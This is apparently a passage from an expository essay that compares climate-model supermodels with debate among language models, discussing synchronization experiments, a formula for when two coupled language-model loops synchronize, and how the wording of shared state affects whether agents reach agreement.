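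Duane (2013), in *Interactive vs. Non-Interactive Ensembles for Weather Prediction and Climate Projection*, compared supermodels of this simpler kind with weighted averages of model outputs. The supermodel was better when the driving forces were extremely large or small, as in the 2023 example. When the models differed by realistic amounts, a weighted average was adequate. Duane hypothesized that supermodels help when their members behave in qualitatively different ways, and that averaging is probably enough in other cases.

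Synchronization without training has brought little improvement. In *Implementation and validation of a supermodelling framework into CESM version 2.1.5* (2024), Chapman, Schevenhoven and colleagues connected two generations of an American atmosphere model and gave them equal weight. The models exchanged winds and temperatures every six hours and synchronized after about 15 days. The correlation between them was 0.992 for one major winter pressure pattern over the North Pacific and North America. Averaging the connected runs gave 5% less error for surface winds and 3% more for rainfall than averaging separate runs. Chapman and colleagues also looked for improvements in local structures, such as a better-placed rain band, and found none.

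### An analogy with debate

A vote among language models is like an average of separate climate runs, while a debate is like a supermodel, in which the members influence one another before they finish. The climate experiments suggest that this influence produces agreement but does not make it accurate. Accuracy also required connections trained against observations and members whose errors could offset one another.

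In ordinary debate, the language models are connected, as in a supermodel, but nobody adjusts their influence on one another by checking the group's results against known answers. How far a debater moves towards a peer depends instead on its earlier training and the wording of the prompt. The debate method of Zhu and colleagues is closer to a supermodel, because it rewarded correct answers and trained models to take account of one another's stated confidence. Kallem's aggregator also learned from known answers, but it combined finished answers, so it is more like a weighted average of climate outputs.

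If three models all wrongly treat the seahorse emoji as real, training the connections between them can change only which model's error counts most. Pokharel and Dantu found that their groups settled within the range of the members' estimated hidden credences, or anchors. If those anchors were 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 for a false claim, the group's credence in it would still be at least 0.80.

Exchanging reasoning is more likely to help when models reach the same wrong answer by different routes, as the two atmospheres did. One model might misread a condition in a maths problem while another makes an arithmetic error. If they exchanged their steps, each could correct the other's mistake, whereas a vote would confirm the wrong answer. Something similar happened when ChatGPT and Bard debated the download problem, but their wrong answers differed. It is not known how often models correct each other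 when their wrong answers match.

The analogy has limits. Temperatures can be averaged, but drug targets such as KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D cannot. Climate scientists also have decades of observations of a single system whose physics stays the same, whereas users ask language models about many unrelated subjects. Connections between models that were trained on chemistry questions might not suit legal ones, and training them on other questions could not supply a birthday that none of the models had learned.

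*Synchronicity From Synchronized Chaos* (2011) requires each model combined in this way to be able to take in new measurements of the real process as it runs. A model that can do this can also take in the other models' states. Language models can read retrieved evidence, but another model's message is a poor substitute for a measurement if that model learned the same falsehood.

Researchers have used supermodels outside climate science, for example to simulate tumour growth in *Supermodeling of tumor dynamics with parallel isogeometric analysis solver* (2019). However, two literature searches, neither exhaustive, found no work that applies supermodels to language models, so the idea that trained connections would make debate more accurate is untested in this form.

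### Coupling two language-model loops

*Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026) found that discussions among language models could also end in different decisions after tiny changes, even with the randomness in the models' output switched off. The paper does not claim that these discussions are chaotic in the mathematical sense, and it leaves the link between this sensitivity and accuracy to later work.

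Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a simpler system in which the mathematics of chaos does apply. A language model normally generates one token at a time, and each token is added to its input before it generates the next. Jones instead fed back a blend of all possible tokens, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. At each step, the input was only the fixed prompt and the latest blend. Qwen2.5-0.5B either settled into a repeating text or behaved chaotically, depending on the temperature and on a fixed shift applied to its internal state.

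Jones then ran two copies of this loop and mixed their outputs at every step. If *F*(*x*) is the blend that one copy produces after reading *x*, the next inputs for copies A and B are

*x*′_A = (1 − *c*)*F*(*x*_A) + *cF*(*x*_B)

*x*′_B = (1 − *c*)*F*(*x*_B) + *cF*(*x*_A)

where *c* is the share that each copy takes from the other. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

*x*′_A − *x*′_B = (1 − 2*c*)[*F*(*x*_A) − *F*(*x*_B)]

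On average, the loop stretches a small difference by a factor of e^λ per step, and the mixing multiplies it by 1 − 2*c*. The difference therefore grows at an average rate of

λ + ln|1 − 2*c*|

per step. This rate is zero when *c* = (1 − e^−λ)/2. For λ = 0.2, that is 0.09, so the copies should synchronize if each takes more than about 9% of its input from the other. At *c* = 0.5, both receive the same input and match at once.

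The measured growth rates were within 0.051 per step of the values this formula gives. The formula was less accurate for the point at which pairs synchronized. In the runs below, the copies started close together and ran for 3,000 steps. Jones counted them as synchronized only if their relative difference stayed below one part in 100 million for the last 500 steps.

| λ of a single loop | Predicted threshold for *c* | Observed threshold |
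|---|---|---|
| 0.098 | 0.046 | 0.04–0.05 |
| 0.196 | 0.089 | 0.15–0.16 |
| 0.437 | 0.177 | 0.22–0.23 |

In runs of 10,000 steps, the middle pair locked at a coupling between 0.12 and 0.15, still above the prediction. At couplings of about 0.11, its copies became almost identical, then repeatedly burst apart and came back together. A likely reason is that λ is an average, and the copies separate faster than average on some stretches of a chaotic path.

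The formula contains only the loop's sensitivity and the strength of the coupling, so it can predict whether the copies will agree but not whether what they write is true. The prompt was a greeting, not a question. Once synchronized, the two copies wrote identical text, and they would do so just as readily if that text were false. Their errors therefore could not offset each other, and a synchronized pair counts as one effective vote. Jones also cautions that agents whose contexts grow, as they do in a debate, form a different system.

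Whether a group of agents synchronizes can depend on the wording of the text they read. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed 17 agents on a circle. At each step, an agent read a description of the others' relative positions and chose to advance, stay or move back. No agent was told to line up. With GPT-5.4-mini, the agents lined up in all 12 runs when the description was a short numerical summary, and in none when it was a histogram. With a Claude model at the stronger of two couplings, they lined up in every run with the histogram and in none with the summary.

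The circle had no correct position, so these results also measure only agreement. But the designer of a debate similarly chooses whether to show each member a count of its peers' answers, a summary or the full messages. That choice could affect whether the group reaches a consensus, even if the answers stay the same.
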